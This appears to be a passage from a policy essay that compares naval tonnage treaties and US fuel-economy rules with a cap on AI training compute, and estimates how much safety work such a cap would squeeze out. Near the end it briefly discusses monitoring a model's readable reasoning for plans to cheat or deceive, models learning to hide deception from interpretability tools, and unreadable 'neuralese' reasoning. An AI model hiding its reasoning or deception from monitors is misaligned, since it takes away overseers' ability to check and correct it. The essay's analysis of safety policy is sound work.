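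Fuel did not count towards the 600 tons, but it could make up 150 of Tomozuru's 738 tons at full load, and it lay low in the hull, so it worked as ballast. On the night she capsized, she had used much of her fuel and fresh water but still had all her torpedoes. Her centre of gravity was more than 1.3 metres above the waterline. Chidori's trials had not tested the class in such a dangerous condition.

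The navy then rebuilt the class. It replaced the 5-inch guns with smaller ones, removed two of the four torpedo tubes and lowered the bridge by one level. Navypedia puts the reduction in armament at more than 60 tons and the new ballast at 98 tons. The boats lost 2 knots and almost half their range, but they now handled satisfactorily in rough seas. Their standard displacement rose from 535 tons to 600, exactly the limit for the treaty exemption. A stable boat would therefore have fitted within the exemption from the start if the navy had accepted fewer weapons. The navy cancelled the other sixteen of the twenty planned boats and ordered a safer design.

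Destroyers that did count toward the treaty limits had the same trouble. The Hatsuharu class was meant to carry nearly the same armament as the earlier Special-Class destroyers on about 300 tons less. The naval staff asked for six torpedo tubes, but the designers fitted nine. At high speed, the first ship leaned 38 degrees when its rudder was turned only 10 degrees. After the loss of Tomozuru, the navy removed three of the tubes, moved a gun down from its raised position and added about 70 tons of ballast. The navy drew up a separate plan for every ship that needed remodelling and did the work in 1934 and 1935.

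### The Fourth Fleet in a typhoon

Stability was only part of the problem. On 26 September 1935, a typhoon struck ships of the Fourth Fleet during manoeuvres about 250 miles off the north-east coast of Japan and damaged every ship caught in it. The waves broke the bows off two Special-Class destroyers, Hatsuyuki and Yugiri, crushed part of Ryujo's bridge, damaged the flight deck of the carrier Hosho and opened up the welded bow of the cruiser Mogami.

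The navy kept the details secret. The Auckland Star's *Fierce Typhoon* (1935), a short report from Tokyo, blamed a collision between four destroyers and a carrier. It reported one sailor killed, ten injured, and 54 swept overboard and believed drowned, which would bring the death toll to 55.

Kobayashi's *The 4th Fleet incident* explains how the destroyers broke. Designers of the time calculated a hull's strength by imagining it on a wave as long as the ship and a twentieth as high, or 5.5 metres for a ship of 110 metres. The cruiser Nachi recorded waves 100 to 150 metres long and 10 to 15 metres high, so their height was about a tenth of their length. When a destroyer lay in the trough between two such waves, the water held up its ends and its middle sagged, squeezing the deck plates together. The steeper wave raised the stress by 45 per cent amidships and by 69 per cent near the bow. The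 deck wrinkled, the wrinkles opened into cracks as the ship pitched, and the bow came off.

Most ships have strength to spare near the ends, where the bending is weaker. The designers of the Special Class had saved weight by thinning the structure there until the stress was as high as amidships. The ships had then come out heavier than planned, which reduced the margin further. None of this had caused obvious trouble in seven years of service. In July 1935 an officer at Yokosuka found wrinkles in the deck of another ship of the class, Murakumo. He blamed a serious lack of strength and advised the navy to reconsider sending the class on the coming manoeuvres. His superior feared a scandal and had only Murakumo reinforced.

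Kobayashi traces the weakness back to the Washington Treaty, which he says led Japan to demand more fighting power from each ship. The treaty can only have done this indirectly, by leaving Japan with fewer battleships than Britain or the United States, a gap the navy hoped to make up for with better ships of other types. The treaty put no limit on the total tonnage of destroyers, and its limit of 10,000 tons per ship was several times what a destroyer weighed. The navy ordered the Special Class before the 1930 treaty existed, so no rule would have stopped the designers from adding 100 tons of steel.

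Repairing the ships was far more trouble than building them with the extra steel would have been. Dockyards stripped almost all the plating and decks from most of the small ships, separated the bridges from the hulls, and propped the bridges up on logs. The navy went back to rivets for the joints that mattered most to a ship's strength, because its builders had used welding before they understood it well. The dockyards finished most of the reinforcement by the end of 1936 and the rest by the end of 1938.

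British designers had no reason to economise on the water in Nelson's side tanks, since by their reckoning it did not count towards the 35,000-ton limit and it slowed the ship only slightly. Designers did have a reason to economise on stability and strength, because ballast and thicker plating left less weight for guns and torpedoes, and no treaty set a minimum for either quality. A navy could also lose much of both without noticing, because a ship with too little stability or strength behaves well enough until the sea is rough enough to expose the weakness.

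Navies could make that mistake without a treaty. In December 1944 a typhoon caught an American force off the Philippines and sank the destroyers Hull, Monaghan and Spence, killing more than 700 men. Spence belonged to a class designed after the tonnage limits lapsed. All three ships were low on fuel, and their captains had kept the empty tanks free for refuelling instead of filling them with seawater.

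## When a limit on a total squeezes out protection

Designers working to a tonnage limit sometimes gave up armour or stability, as in Wasp and Tomozuru, and sometimes gave up aircraft or speed, as in Illustrious and Algérie. A simple weight budget helps to explain the difference:

hull + machinery + fighting power + protection = D

Here D is the displacement allowed by the rules, and fighting power covers guns, ammunition and aircraft. Suppose a navy wants a ship of 25,000 tons but a treaty limits it to 20,000. (These numbers are illustrative.) The hull takes 40 per cent of the displacement, so it shrinks from 10,000 tons to 8,000. The machinery stays at 3,000 tons because the navy wants the same speed. That leaves 9,000 tons for fighting power and protection together instead of 12,000, and the designer has to decide how to divide the 3,000-ton cut between them.

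| Tons | No limit | Fighting power fixed | Protection fixed | Constant shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 10,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Machinery | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Fighting power | 6,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Protection | 6,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 4,500 |
| Total | 25,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

If the naval staff fixes the guns and aircraft before the designer starts, every lost ton comes out of protection, and a 20 per cent cut in the ship's tonnage becomes a 50 per cent cut in its protection. Ark Royal's designers were in roughly this position, but Henderson fixed the armour first for Illustrious.

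The last column describes a designer with no fixed requirements, who moves tons between fighting power (F) and protection (P) until one more ton would be worth the same in either. Suppose the value of one more ton is inversely proportional to the tons already there, and the designer cares equally about both uses. Then 1/F = 1/P, so the two get equal tonnage, and the treaty cuts both by a quarter.

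Most real designers fall somewhere between these cases. Let f be the rate at which the next ton of fighting power becomes more valuable as the designer takes tons away, and let p be the same rate for protection. For a small cut in the budget, the part of the loss that falls on protection is

f ÷ (f + p).

If the staff will not give up a single aircraft, f is very large and protection bears nearly the whole cut, whereas it bears almost none if they will not accept thinner armour, because p is then very large. The size of the cut to protection therefore depends less on how highly a navy rates protection overall than on how rigid its other requirements are. A navy could think armour very important and still lose most of it if it had already committed the weight to something else.

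### When protection falls

A limit has an effect only if it binds, meaning that the navy would otherwise have built a bigger ship. The binding figure may be lower than the treaty's, as it was for Ark Royal, whose size was limited by Britain's own proposal.

For a limit to squeeze out protection, the protection must also count towards the total and be heavy enough to be worth cutting. By British reckoning, the water in Nelson's side tanks did not count. A designer who needs to save 3,000 tons saves only a thirtieth of that by removing a 100-ton item. The first tons of protection are also usually the most useful, because they go around the magazines. Designers who are counting every ton can still cut small items, as may have happened with Ark Royal's diesel generators.

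Even when a limit leads a navy to drop armour, the ship may not become much easier to sink if the navy has a cheap substitute that does not count toward the limit. Training damage-control crews better, for example, adds no weight. But navies had no such substitute for the width of hull that a full torpedo defence needed.

For a limit on total tonnage to squeeze out protection, the designer must also be more willing to give up the next ton of protection than the next ton of performance. This was true of the French when they designed the cruiser Duquesne, but much less true a few years later when they designed Algérie under the same 10,000-ton limit.

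Under a compute cap, training that makes a model more capable and training that makes it safer would similarly count toward one limit. The pressure to cut would be greatest for safety work that uses many of the operations counted under the cap. Cutting work that uses hardly any, such as guarding the finished model against theft, would free almost no compute for improving capability.

### What other people can see

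A designer's priorities depend partly on what superiors can check. A navy can time a ship over a measured mile and count her guns, but it may not learn how well she is protected until an enemy hits her. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom studied the same problem in employment in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They begin with a dispute over paying teachers based on pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to concentrate on the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

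In the model, a worker divides attention between tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some of them. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus for one more unit of the measured work is

bonus = B₁ − k × B₂,

where B₁ is what that unit is worth to the employer, B₂ is what a unit of the unmeasured work is worth, and k is the amount of unmeasured work that the worker drops for each extra unit of the measured kind. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 12 and k is one half, the right bonus is 4, although the measured work is worth 10. If k were 1, the employer would do better with no bonus at all.

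Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder remodelling a house. The owner can see whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure care over details, and the job is worthless without some care. Any bonus for finishing on time would draw all the builder's attention to speed, so the owner does best to pay a fixed sum. This assumes the builder will do some work without a bonus, which is plausible for most people.

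A tonnage limit caps an input without rewarding output. The navies themselves rewarded measurable performance. The Americans paid shipbuilders to save weight, and the Japanese staff gave Tomozuru's designers exact figures for speed, range, guns and torpedo tubes. The limits added competition for weight, so each ton of ballast or armour came at the expense of something the staff could count. AI developers have a similar incentive, since a benchmark score is easier to publish than evidence that a model will behave well in situations nobody has tested.

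An employer can also encourage an unmeasured task by reducing the reward for the tasks that compete with it. The treaties did this to a small extent by limiting gun calibre, because a cruiser designer could no longer use the weight saved on armour to fit a 10-inch gun.

### Who loses when protection fails

Holmstrom and Milgrom also compare a contractor who uses his own equipment with an employee who uses the firm's. A contractor who neglects a machine has to replace it, so a client can pay him generously for output without worrying much about maintenance. An employee on the same terms might wear out the firm's machine. Holmstrom and Milgrom find this pattern in fast food, where franchisees paid the company at most a tenth of their sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit.

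A navy is in the contractor's position. If it makes the armour too thin, it loses its own trained crew and its own ship, which takes years to replace. The sailors suffer most and do not choose the design, but their admirals still have strong reasons to care.

Much of the harm from an unsafe AI system would fall on people outside the company that made it, such as the victims of an attack it helped someone plan. The developer could lose customers or have to pay damages, and a model that ignores instructions is also a worse product. But the developer would bear only part of the loss, so it might spend too little on safety even if nobody limited its compute. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a comparable case, first described by the economists Greenwald and Stiglitz. Householders with fire insurance have too little reason to prevent fires, so it can make sense for a government to subsidise fire extinguishers.

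Suppose the designer in the weight budget example bears only a fraction s of the loss when protection fails. The condition for the best split between fighting power (F) and protection (P) changes from 1/F = 1/P to 1/F = s/P, so P = s × F. With s at one fifth, the designer of the 25,000-ton ship would put 10,000 tons into fighting power and only 2,000 into protection, 4,000 tons less than if the designer bore the whole loss. The treaty limit would then reduce protection by only another 500 tons, to 1,500.

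Those proportions hold only if the designer is willing to give up some of each. A designer who insisted on keeping all 10,000 tons of fighting power would have only 9,000 available, and the protection would disappear altogether. A developer racing a rival might behave like this under a compute cap if it felt it could not risk falling behind in capability. So a cap could do little or great damage to safety work, depending on how rigid the developer's capability target was.

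### Fuel economy and lighter cars

American fuel-economy rules provide far more data for testing the model than the naval treaties do. Cars also involve both kinds of harm, because a heavy car tends to protect its occupants and endanger those in the car it hits.

Congress created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo. Each manufacturer's new cars had to average 18 miles per gallon in the 1978 model year and 27.5 by 1985. Manufacturers that fell short owed $50 per car for each mile per gallon below the standard. The rules did not limit weight, but lighter cars use less fuel, so manufacturers had a reason to make their cars lighter.

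Crandall and Graham (1989), in *The Effect of Fuel Economy Standards on Automobile Safety*, concluded that this had cost lives. They first modelled how manufacturers chose the weight of their cars, and estimated that 1989 models were about 500 pounds, or 14 per cent, lighter than they would have been without the rules. They then took an equation from Leonard Evans, a researcher at General Motors, for an occupant's relative risk of dying in a car of mass m kilograms:

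L(m) = a × exp(−0.00106 × m).

Since 500 pounds is about 227 kilograms, the lighter car multiplies the risk by exp(0.00106 × 227), or about 1.27. Evans also gave a lower coefficient, 0.00058, which allows for people in lighter cars taking more care, for instance by wearing seat belts more often. With that coefficient, the risk is multiplied by about 1.14.

At the 1985 death rate, about 17,800 people would die in one model year's cars over the cars' ten-year life. Crandall and Graham attributed 2,200 to 3,900 of those deaths to CAFE. Once ten such model years were on the road together, CAFE would cause about that many deaths each calendar year.

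To check the result, they also compared national death rates with the weight of cars from 1947 to 1981. Ahmad and Greene (2005), in *Effect of Fuel Economy on Automobile Safety*, point out that this was weak evidence, because the standards were in force for only the last four of those years and Americans take about 15 years to replace all the cars on their roads. In data for 1966 to 2002, Ahmad and Greene found that higher fuel economy was associated with fewer deaths. They did not claim that fuel economy had prevented deaths, because some versions of their equations gave no significant result. An earlier study by Noland, which they summarise, found that higher fuel economy was associated with more deaths only if the data included 1975 to 1977. National totals are probably too crude to settle the question, since seat-belt use, speed limits and drinking laws were changing in the same years.

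Experts who looked at more detailed evidence did not agree either. According to the US Transportation Research Board, most members of a National Research Council committee thought that the smaller, lighter cars of the late 1970s and early 1980s probably led to 1,300 to 2,600 deaths in 1993. They were unsure how many of these deaths to blame on the rules, because some buyers had chosen small cars to save on fuel. The two dissenting members, Greene and Keller, argued in *A Dissent on Safety Issues* that a car's weight, size and engine power are correlated, and that weight also varies with the driver's age, so it is hard to tell which of these factors makes a crash fatal.

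Whoever is driving, when two cars collide, the lighter one changes speed more sharply, which puts its occupants in more danger. If every car loses the same proportion of its weight, no car becomes lighter relative to the others. Greene and Keller used a government model to estimate the effect of making all cars and light trucks 10 per cent lighter. As Ahmad and Greene report, the model gave only 16 more deaths in crashes involving more than one road user, too few to distinguish from zero. It gave 830 more in rollovers and crashes into fixed objects, but the dissenters saw no simple law of physics that required this.

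### Two later studies with opposite results

Economists later studied the mix of vehicles on the road instead of treating the average car as typical. Their results still differ because they looked at different ways a manufacturer can meet the standard.

Jacobsen (2013), in *Fuel Economy and Safety*, studied buyers switching between vehicle classes. A manufacturer can raise its average fuel economy by making large cars more expensive and small ones cheaper. He assumed that the vehicles stayed the same, and separated the risk from each class of vehicle from the risk from its drivers. After adjusting for the vehicles, drivers of large pickups were nearly four times as likely to be in a fatal crash as minivan drivers. Many of them live in rural areas, where roads are more dangerous, and they still face that risk when they buy a smaller vehicle.

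If drivers were all alike, raising the standards by one mile per gallon would have saved about 135 lives a year. After including the differences between drivers, Jacobsen estimated that it would instead cause about 149 extra deaths a year, a loss valued at 33 cents per gallon of petrol saved. Much of the harm came from having separate standards for cars and light trucks, which gave manufacturers a reason to make cars lighter but not to move buyers out of trucks. Under a single standard for both, the extra deaths almost disappeared.

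Bento, Gillingham and Roth (2017), in *The Effect of Fuel Economy Standards on Vehicle Weight Dispersion*, made nearly the opposite assumption, that drivers stayed in the same class of vehicle, and asked how manufacturers had changed the weight of each model. They compared models sold between 1954 and 2005, and measured how strict the rules were for each company by the gap between the standard and the fuel economy it would probably have reached anyway. For every mile per gallon added to the standard, American manufacturers took about 32 pounds off the average car, but about 52 pounds off cars near the lighter end of the range and closer to 30 off heavier ones. The rules therefore widened the differences in weight among much of the American-made fleet.

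The paper then used police reports on 17 million accidents in 13 states to estimate how the risk of death depends on the vehicles' average weight and the difference between their weights. A bigger difference made crashes deadlier, but a lower average made them less deadly. The paper also simulated the accidents of 2005 with the weight that CAFE had removed added back. From the rise in deaths, it estimated that the standards were saving 171 lives a year in the 13 states and 393 across the country, or 439 if only American manufacturers had changed their cars.

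The result conflicts with Crandall and Graham partly because the earlier study counted only deaths inside the lighter car. Bento and colleagues also counted deaths in other vehicles, which fall when a car loses weight. The studies also disagree about single-vehicle crashes. Evans had found that people in lighter cars were more likely to die in such crashes, while Bento and colleagues found the reverse and attributed it to the greater energy that a heavy car has to absorb.

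Car size may explain some of this disagreement. In the 1970s and 1980s, manufacturers usually made cars shorter and narrower as they made them lighter, so a study that looks only at weight can attribute to it deaths that were caused by the loss of crumple space. Van Auken and Zellner, whose work Ahmad and Greene describe, found that removing weight reduced deaths, while making cars shorter and narrower increased them by about as much. The main estimate by Bento and colleagues holds each car's size fixed, but they report that CAFE still saved lives when they adjusted size too.

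The two later results measure different things, so they can't be compared directly and could both be right. Jacobsen's 149 deaths are the effect of one extra mile per gallon through changes in what people buy, while the 393 lives are the effect of the whole programme through changes in how manufacturers build each model. The total effect of the rules also depends on things that neither estimate includes, such as people driving further because each mile costs less.

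### What the cars add to the weight budget

The evidence from cars supports the idea that a limit has to bind to have an effect. Asian manufacturers already met the fuel economy standards, and Bento and colleagues found that tightening the standards by a mile per gallon usually changed the weight of these manufacturers' cars by less than 3 pounds. The Asian manufacturers did make some of their lighter cars heavier when the rules tightened on their American competitors, possibly to attract buyers who wanted the weight those competitors had removed. European manufacturers mostly paid the fines instead of meeting the standards, an option they would not have had under an absolute cap.

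Carmakers also seem to have cut weight where customers would mind least. Bento and colleagues suggest that small-car buyers care more about price, so manufacturers removed weight from those models and spent money on better technology for larger ones. According to Ahmad and Greene, new cars and light trucks together weighed only 2.1 per cent less in 2003 than in 1975 but went 58.8 per cent further on a gallon. Part of the weight had returned because more people were buying trucks, but engineers had also found other ways to save fuel, much as naval designers learned to fit more armour into 10,000 tons.

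Weight was a poor measure of a car's safety. Manufacturers removed hundreds of pounds from their cars, and researchers still disagree about whether more people died as a result. If a compute cap led developers to use fewer operations for safety training, that alone would not show that their models had become more dangerous. The developers might have dropped work that did little good, or found a way to do the same work with less compute.

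The US regulator, NHTSA, does think that the early standards made small cars more dangerous for the people in them. In *The Safer Affordable Fuel Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), a proposal to loosen the standards, NHTSA says it had some success when it later tied each vehicle's target to its footprint, the area between the wheels, so that manufacturers gained less by making cars smaller. It also says that the easier standards for light trucks led manufacturers to almost stop making station wagons, which count as cars, and to make minivans and crossovers, which count as trucks, instead.

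The head of NHTSA signed the final version, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), on 25 September 2026. Three days later, the US Department of Transportation's press release *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative* said the rule would save 1,900 lives. The department expected the rule to save them "by encouraging new car sales", which would replace older, less safe cars. It did not mention making cars heavier.

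## Which AI safety work would use up a compute allowance

A cap on training compute would put direct pressure only on safety work that counts towards it, just as the tonnage limits put pressure on Illustrious's armour but not on the water in Nelson's side tanks. Some AI safety work changes the model during training, and some tests or supervises the finished model. One important safeguard, keeping a model's reasoning readable, restricts how developers build the model and uses no identifiable share of the compute.

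Safety work that does not count towards the compute allowance could still lose out to other work, because it needs chips, money, staff and time before a release. The naval treaties similarly left fuel out of a ship's counted tonnage, but the hull still had to carry it.

### Three definitions of training compute

A future cap would probably use one of the definitions of compute written for today's thresholds.

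The most detailed rules on which compute to count are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). An explanatory paragraph in the AI Act refers to computation used in activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". The Commission says developers should generally count all compute that contributes to those capabilities, in particular "any compute directly contributing to parameter updates". It excludes "purely diagnostic processes", such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). It also excludes experiments that help only by teaching the staff something, and the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models that score another model's answers during training.

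California's SB 53 has a shorter definition. According to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total covers the original training run and any "subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Compute therefore counts only if the developer used it to train or change the model.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Any run after pre-training (a model's initial training on large datasets) comes under the separate limit on post-training.

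| Safety work | Commission's guidelines | SB 53 | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Probably not counted | Probably not counted | Not counted |
| Safety post-training | Counted | Counted | Counted, under a separate limit |
| Adversarial training | Counted, usually with the search for attacks | Counted; search unclear | Counted; search unclear |
| Evaluations | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted, unless testers retrain the model |
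| Interpretability | Not counted | Not counted | Mostly not counted |
| Misuse classifiers in use | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Readable reasoning | No separate entry | No separate entry | No separate entry |

Only some of these answers rest on explicit wording, such as the Commission's exclusion of evaluations. The others are inferences from definitions whose drafters wanted to measure capability and gave little thought to safety work.

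The definitions may also change. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that some of the Commission's exclusions could become loopholes. A regulator could close them by counting more kinds of computation, but that might bring more safety work into the total.

The Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could have hidden about the same percentage of excess tonnage by reporting a false draught. Most safety measures with published compute figures use far less than 30 per cent of a training run's compute. If a cap had the same tolerance, a developer could gain more compute from a low estimate than from dropping all its safety training.

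### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove dangerous material, such as instructions for making biological weapons, from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They used a list of keywords to find suspect documents, then a small language model to choose which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train their 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of text on biological threats.

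The share should be even smaller for a larger model, because the compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the compute needed for training depends on the amount of text multiplied by the number of parameters. For a model ten times as big, trained on the same text, the share would fall below 0.1 per cent.

Filtering changes no parameters in the main model, so it falls outside the draft treaty's definition of a training run. The Commission's guidelines are less clear. Removing dangerous knowledge hardly enhances a model's capabilities, but removing badly written text does, and a developer might do both in one pass. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre that does not represent its official position, would exclude data preparation altogether.

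Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, come closer to counting data filtering. They want AI companies to publish audited figures for how they divide their compute, and then to limit the share that goes to capabilities research. Their list of capabilities work includes "data generation or filtering", though they admit that the boundary is hard to define. A filter that only removes dangerous material might not count toward the limit, because they intend the category to cover work that makes models more capable. But the developer would have to show the auditor which kind of filter it was running.

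### Training the model to behave

In post-training, developers teach a model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and report honestly on its own work. People or other models compare its answers, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This training changes the model's parameters, so the compute it uses counts under all three definitions, even when it adds nothing to the model's capabilities.

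Safety fine-tuning has usually taken little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 1 per cent of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used in pre-training. The estimate depends on a guess about how many examples the model processed at each step. It also covers fine-tuning for every purpose, so the safety part must have been smaller. For comparison, armour made up about 21.5 per cent of the design displacement of Illustrious.

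Post-training takes up a larger share of compute in newer models. Erben and colleagues put that share at about 20 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, but most of it went on teaching the model to reason through hard problems. Companies rarely publish how much of their post-training is for safety.

Developers would therefore gain little by cutting safety training under a general cap. If safety training uses 1 per cent of the allowance, dropping it makes room for a pre-training run about 1 per cent bigger.

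The draft treaty's limit on post-training could create much stronger pressure. Scher and colleagues aim it at existing models, but their ban covers "any post-training run" above 10²³ FLOP, which on its face includes new models. The Llama 3 fine-tuning would have used three and a half times the limit. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on a sister model of R1 used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. Scher and colleagues put the base model's training at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the reinforcement learning would have used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or six times the limit.

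A developer with only 10²³ FLOP for post-training would have to divide it between safety and reasoning. Safety training that took 1 per cent of the whole run would take 10 per cent of a post-training budget one tenth the size. Reasoning training also probably adds more capability per operation than further pre-training does, so the developer would gain more capability from each operation it moved from safety to reasoning.

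The treaty's definitions do not settle whether compute is added up across several post-training runs on one model. If each run had its own allowance, as each ship did under the limit on individual displacement, a developer could do its safety training in a separate run without reducing the compute available for other training. But a rival could also do unlimited reasoning training by splitting it into separate runs, so the treaty's inspectors would probably insist on counting the total compute for each model.

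They would also limit any run above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list, and would require inspectors from both the United States and China to agree in writing before it started. A developer with a new method of safety training might have enough compute for it and still wait months for permission.

### Searching for attacks and training against them

In adversarial training, the developer searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and then trains the model to handle them properly. The search can use far more compute than the training.

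Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, while training takes six. Suppose the developer has to try 100 prompts to find one that works, and all the exchanges are the same length. The search then takes 100 × 2 = 200 operations for every 6 used in training, or about 33 times as many, not counting any used to write the prompts.

Adversarial training might therefore use a little or a lot of a compute allowance, depending on whether the search counted. The Commission excludes red-teaming only when it is purely diagnostic. Once the developer trains on the results, they look more like synthetic data (text a model generates for training), and the Commission counts the compute used to generate such data unless the data is publicly accessible. That includes discarded samples, so in the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best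 10 has to count all 100.

A developer could run the same 100 attacks as a test without any of the compute counting toward its allowance. If it had used up its allowance, it could still find and record a weakness but could not train it away. Publishing the attacks would exempt them from the count, but would also give working attacks to anyone who wanted them.

Erben and colleagues would instead count computation that produces training material specific to the model's current state, and exclude computation whose output developers could reuse for other models. Their main example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it. They would count the search because it produced positions suited to the program's skill at that moment.

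Attacks that work only on one version of a model would count against the allowance for the same reason, but a general collection of harmful requests would not. A cap would therefore favour fixed collections over new attacks. That seems a poor incentive, because a model can learn to handle a fixed collection and still fail against an attack it has not seen.

Erben and colleagues would soften the rule by excusing developers from detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of training compute, unless the regulator asked about them. That margin would cover a modest amount of any technique, including adversarial training.

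### Testing and studying the finished model

Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can help someone make a weapon or whether it cheats on a programming task. They use inference compute, and the Commission excludes them by name. They don't change the model, so they also fall outside the other two definitions.

The one exception is training a copy of a model to be as dangerous as possible. Testers sometimes do this to learn the worst the model could do, because a thief or a later user might train it the same way. Under the draft treaty this would be a post-training run, even if the testers deleted the copy afterwards. Scher and colleagues seem to have foreseen the problem, since their treaty's technical body could grant exceptions for some activities, including safety evaluations.

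For most evaluations, delay is a greater burden than compute, because the developer could already be selling the finished model. Staff also have to design the tests and read the results. A compute cap would not directly change the delay or the staff work, but a developer that felt a cap had put it behind might test less to catch up.

Interpretability research studies how a model works internally. One common method trains an additional network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal activity into parts that people can recognise. This can take a lot of compute. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) reports that training hundreds of these networks for a family of small models took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model of 2020.

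None of that would count toward the studied model's allowance under the Commission's guidelines, because the networks are separate from the model and do not improve it. Under the draft treaty, each network might count as a separate training run. But *Gemma Scope* used only about 6 × 10²² FLOP in total, divided among hundreds of runs, so each would be far below the monitoring threshold.

Interpretability research is more at risk from another part of the treaty, which restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Someone who finds out how a model solves problems may also learn how to build a better one. Larsen and Dean face a similar difficulty because they count work that helps both safety and capabilities as capabilities work.

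Researchers can also use their tools during training, for example by penalising a model whenever its internal activity suggests deception. The extra computation would then contribute to parameter updates, so it would probably count against the allowance. Some researchers would rather not train on such signals, because the model might learn to hide the deception from the tool.

### Classifiers that watch for misuse

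A misuse classifier is a separate model that checks users' requests, the main model's answers or both, and blocks the dangerous ones. It runs for as long as the main model is in service. All the thresholds Ansari reviewed apply to training compute, and none creates a duty based on inference, so a developer could run as many classifiers as it could afford. Training the classifier takes a separate, much smaller run.

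The overhead of these classifiers is better documented than that of most safety work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to serve the model, slightly more than armour's share of Illustrious. They also raised the model's refusal rate on ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points.

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues described a design that needs less compute in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). A light check, which partly reuses the main model's internal activity, screens every exchange, and a larger classifier examines only the suspicious ones. Anthropic put the added compute at about 1 per cent, less than a twentieth of the earlier figure, with no loss of protection. This was a much larger proportional saving than French designers made in engine weight to make room for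 the armour of Algérie.

The company had enough reason to do this without a cap, because it pays for the extra compute on every request. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative breakdown of one company's compute, misuse classifiers take 4 per cent and serving customers takes 19 per cent. The classifiers therefore use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers, a ratio much closer to that of Anthropic's first version than its second.

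A treaty could still make classifiers more expensive to run indirectly. Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China could limit how many AI chips are made each year and slow down the chips in use so that inspectors could tell inference from training. If chips were scarce, each chip used to run a classifier would leave one fewer to serve customers.

### How long safety work would delay a developer

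The measured costs are easier to compare as delays. Suppose a cap fixes a developer's training compute, and the developer uses a share s of it for safety work that adds nothing to capability. It builds capability with the remaining 1 − s. Meanwhile, better algorithms and data let each operation achieve more, at a yearly logarithmic rate g. The developer reaches the capability it could have had immediately when

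(1 − s) × exp(g × t) = 1, or t = −ln(1 − s) ÷ g.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. This is close to a threefold gain in efficiency each year, for which g = ln 3, or about 1.10. Other estimates differ, and faster progress shortens the delay.

| Share of training compute | Delay at threefold yearly gains | Delay at tenfold yearly gains |
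|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | 2 days |
| 4% | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| 21.5% (armour's share of Illustrious) | 11½ weeks | 5½ weeks |
| 50% | 33 weeks | 16 weeks |

The 4 per cent row matches the share that Larsen and Dean's illustrative company gives to research outside capabilities, though that is a share of all its compute, not only its training compute. Data filtering and Llama-style fine-tuning belong in the first row or below it. On these figures, a developer under a cap would gain only days by dropping the safety work that counts towards the cap and whose compute use has been measured. If developers had to use as large a share of their allowance on safety as the Admiralty used on armour, dropping that work could gain them almost three months, and they would be much more tempted to do it.

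A rival that did no safety work would stay ahead by the same amount of time, because its algorithms would be improving too. In a close race, even two weeks could matter to the people in charge.

The formula overstates what a developer loses by doing some safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and also easier to sell, so the developer does not lose the whole share. The formula understates the loss from work that takes chips or researchers away from improving algorithms, because such work lowers g. It also leaves out the weeks that evaluations add before a release and the classifiers' running costs.

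### Reasoning that people can read

The formula works worst for readable reasoning. Many current models write out their intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer. A person or another model can read these steps and may notice that the model is planning to cheat or deceive. Ansari lists reading these steps among seven ways of verifying what a running model is doing, and notes that no hardware check is equivalent.

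However, words carry little information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. If a model instead passed itself a list of 4,000 internal numbers, stored at 16 bits each, it could carry up to 64,000 bits from one step to the next. It would use only part of that capacity, but it would not have to turn each thought into a word and back. AI researchers call this kind of reasoning, which people cannot read, "neuralese".

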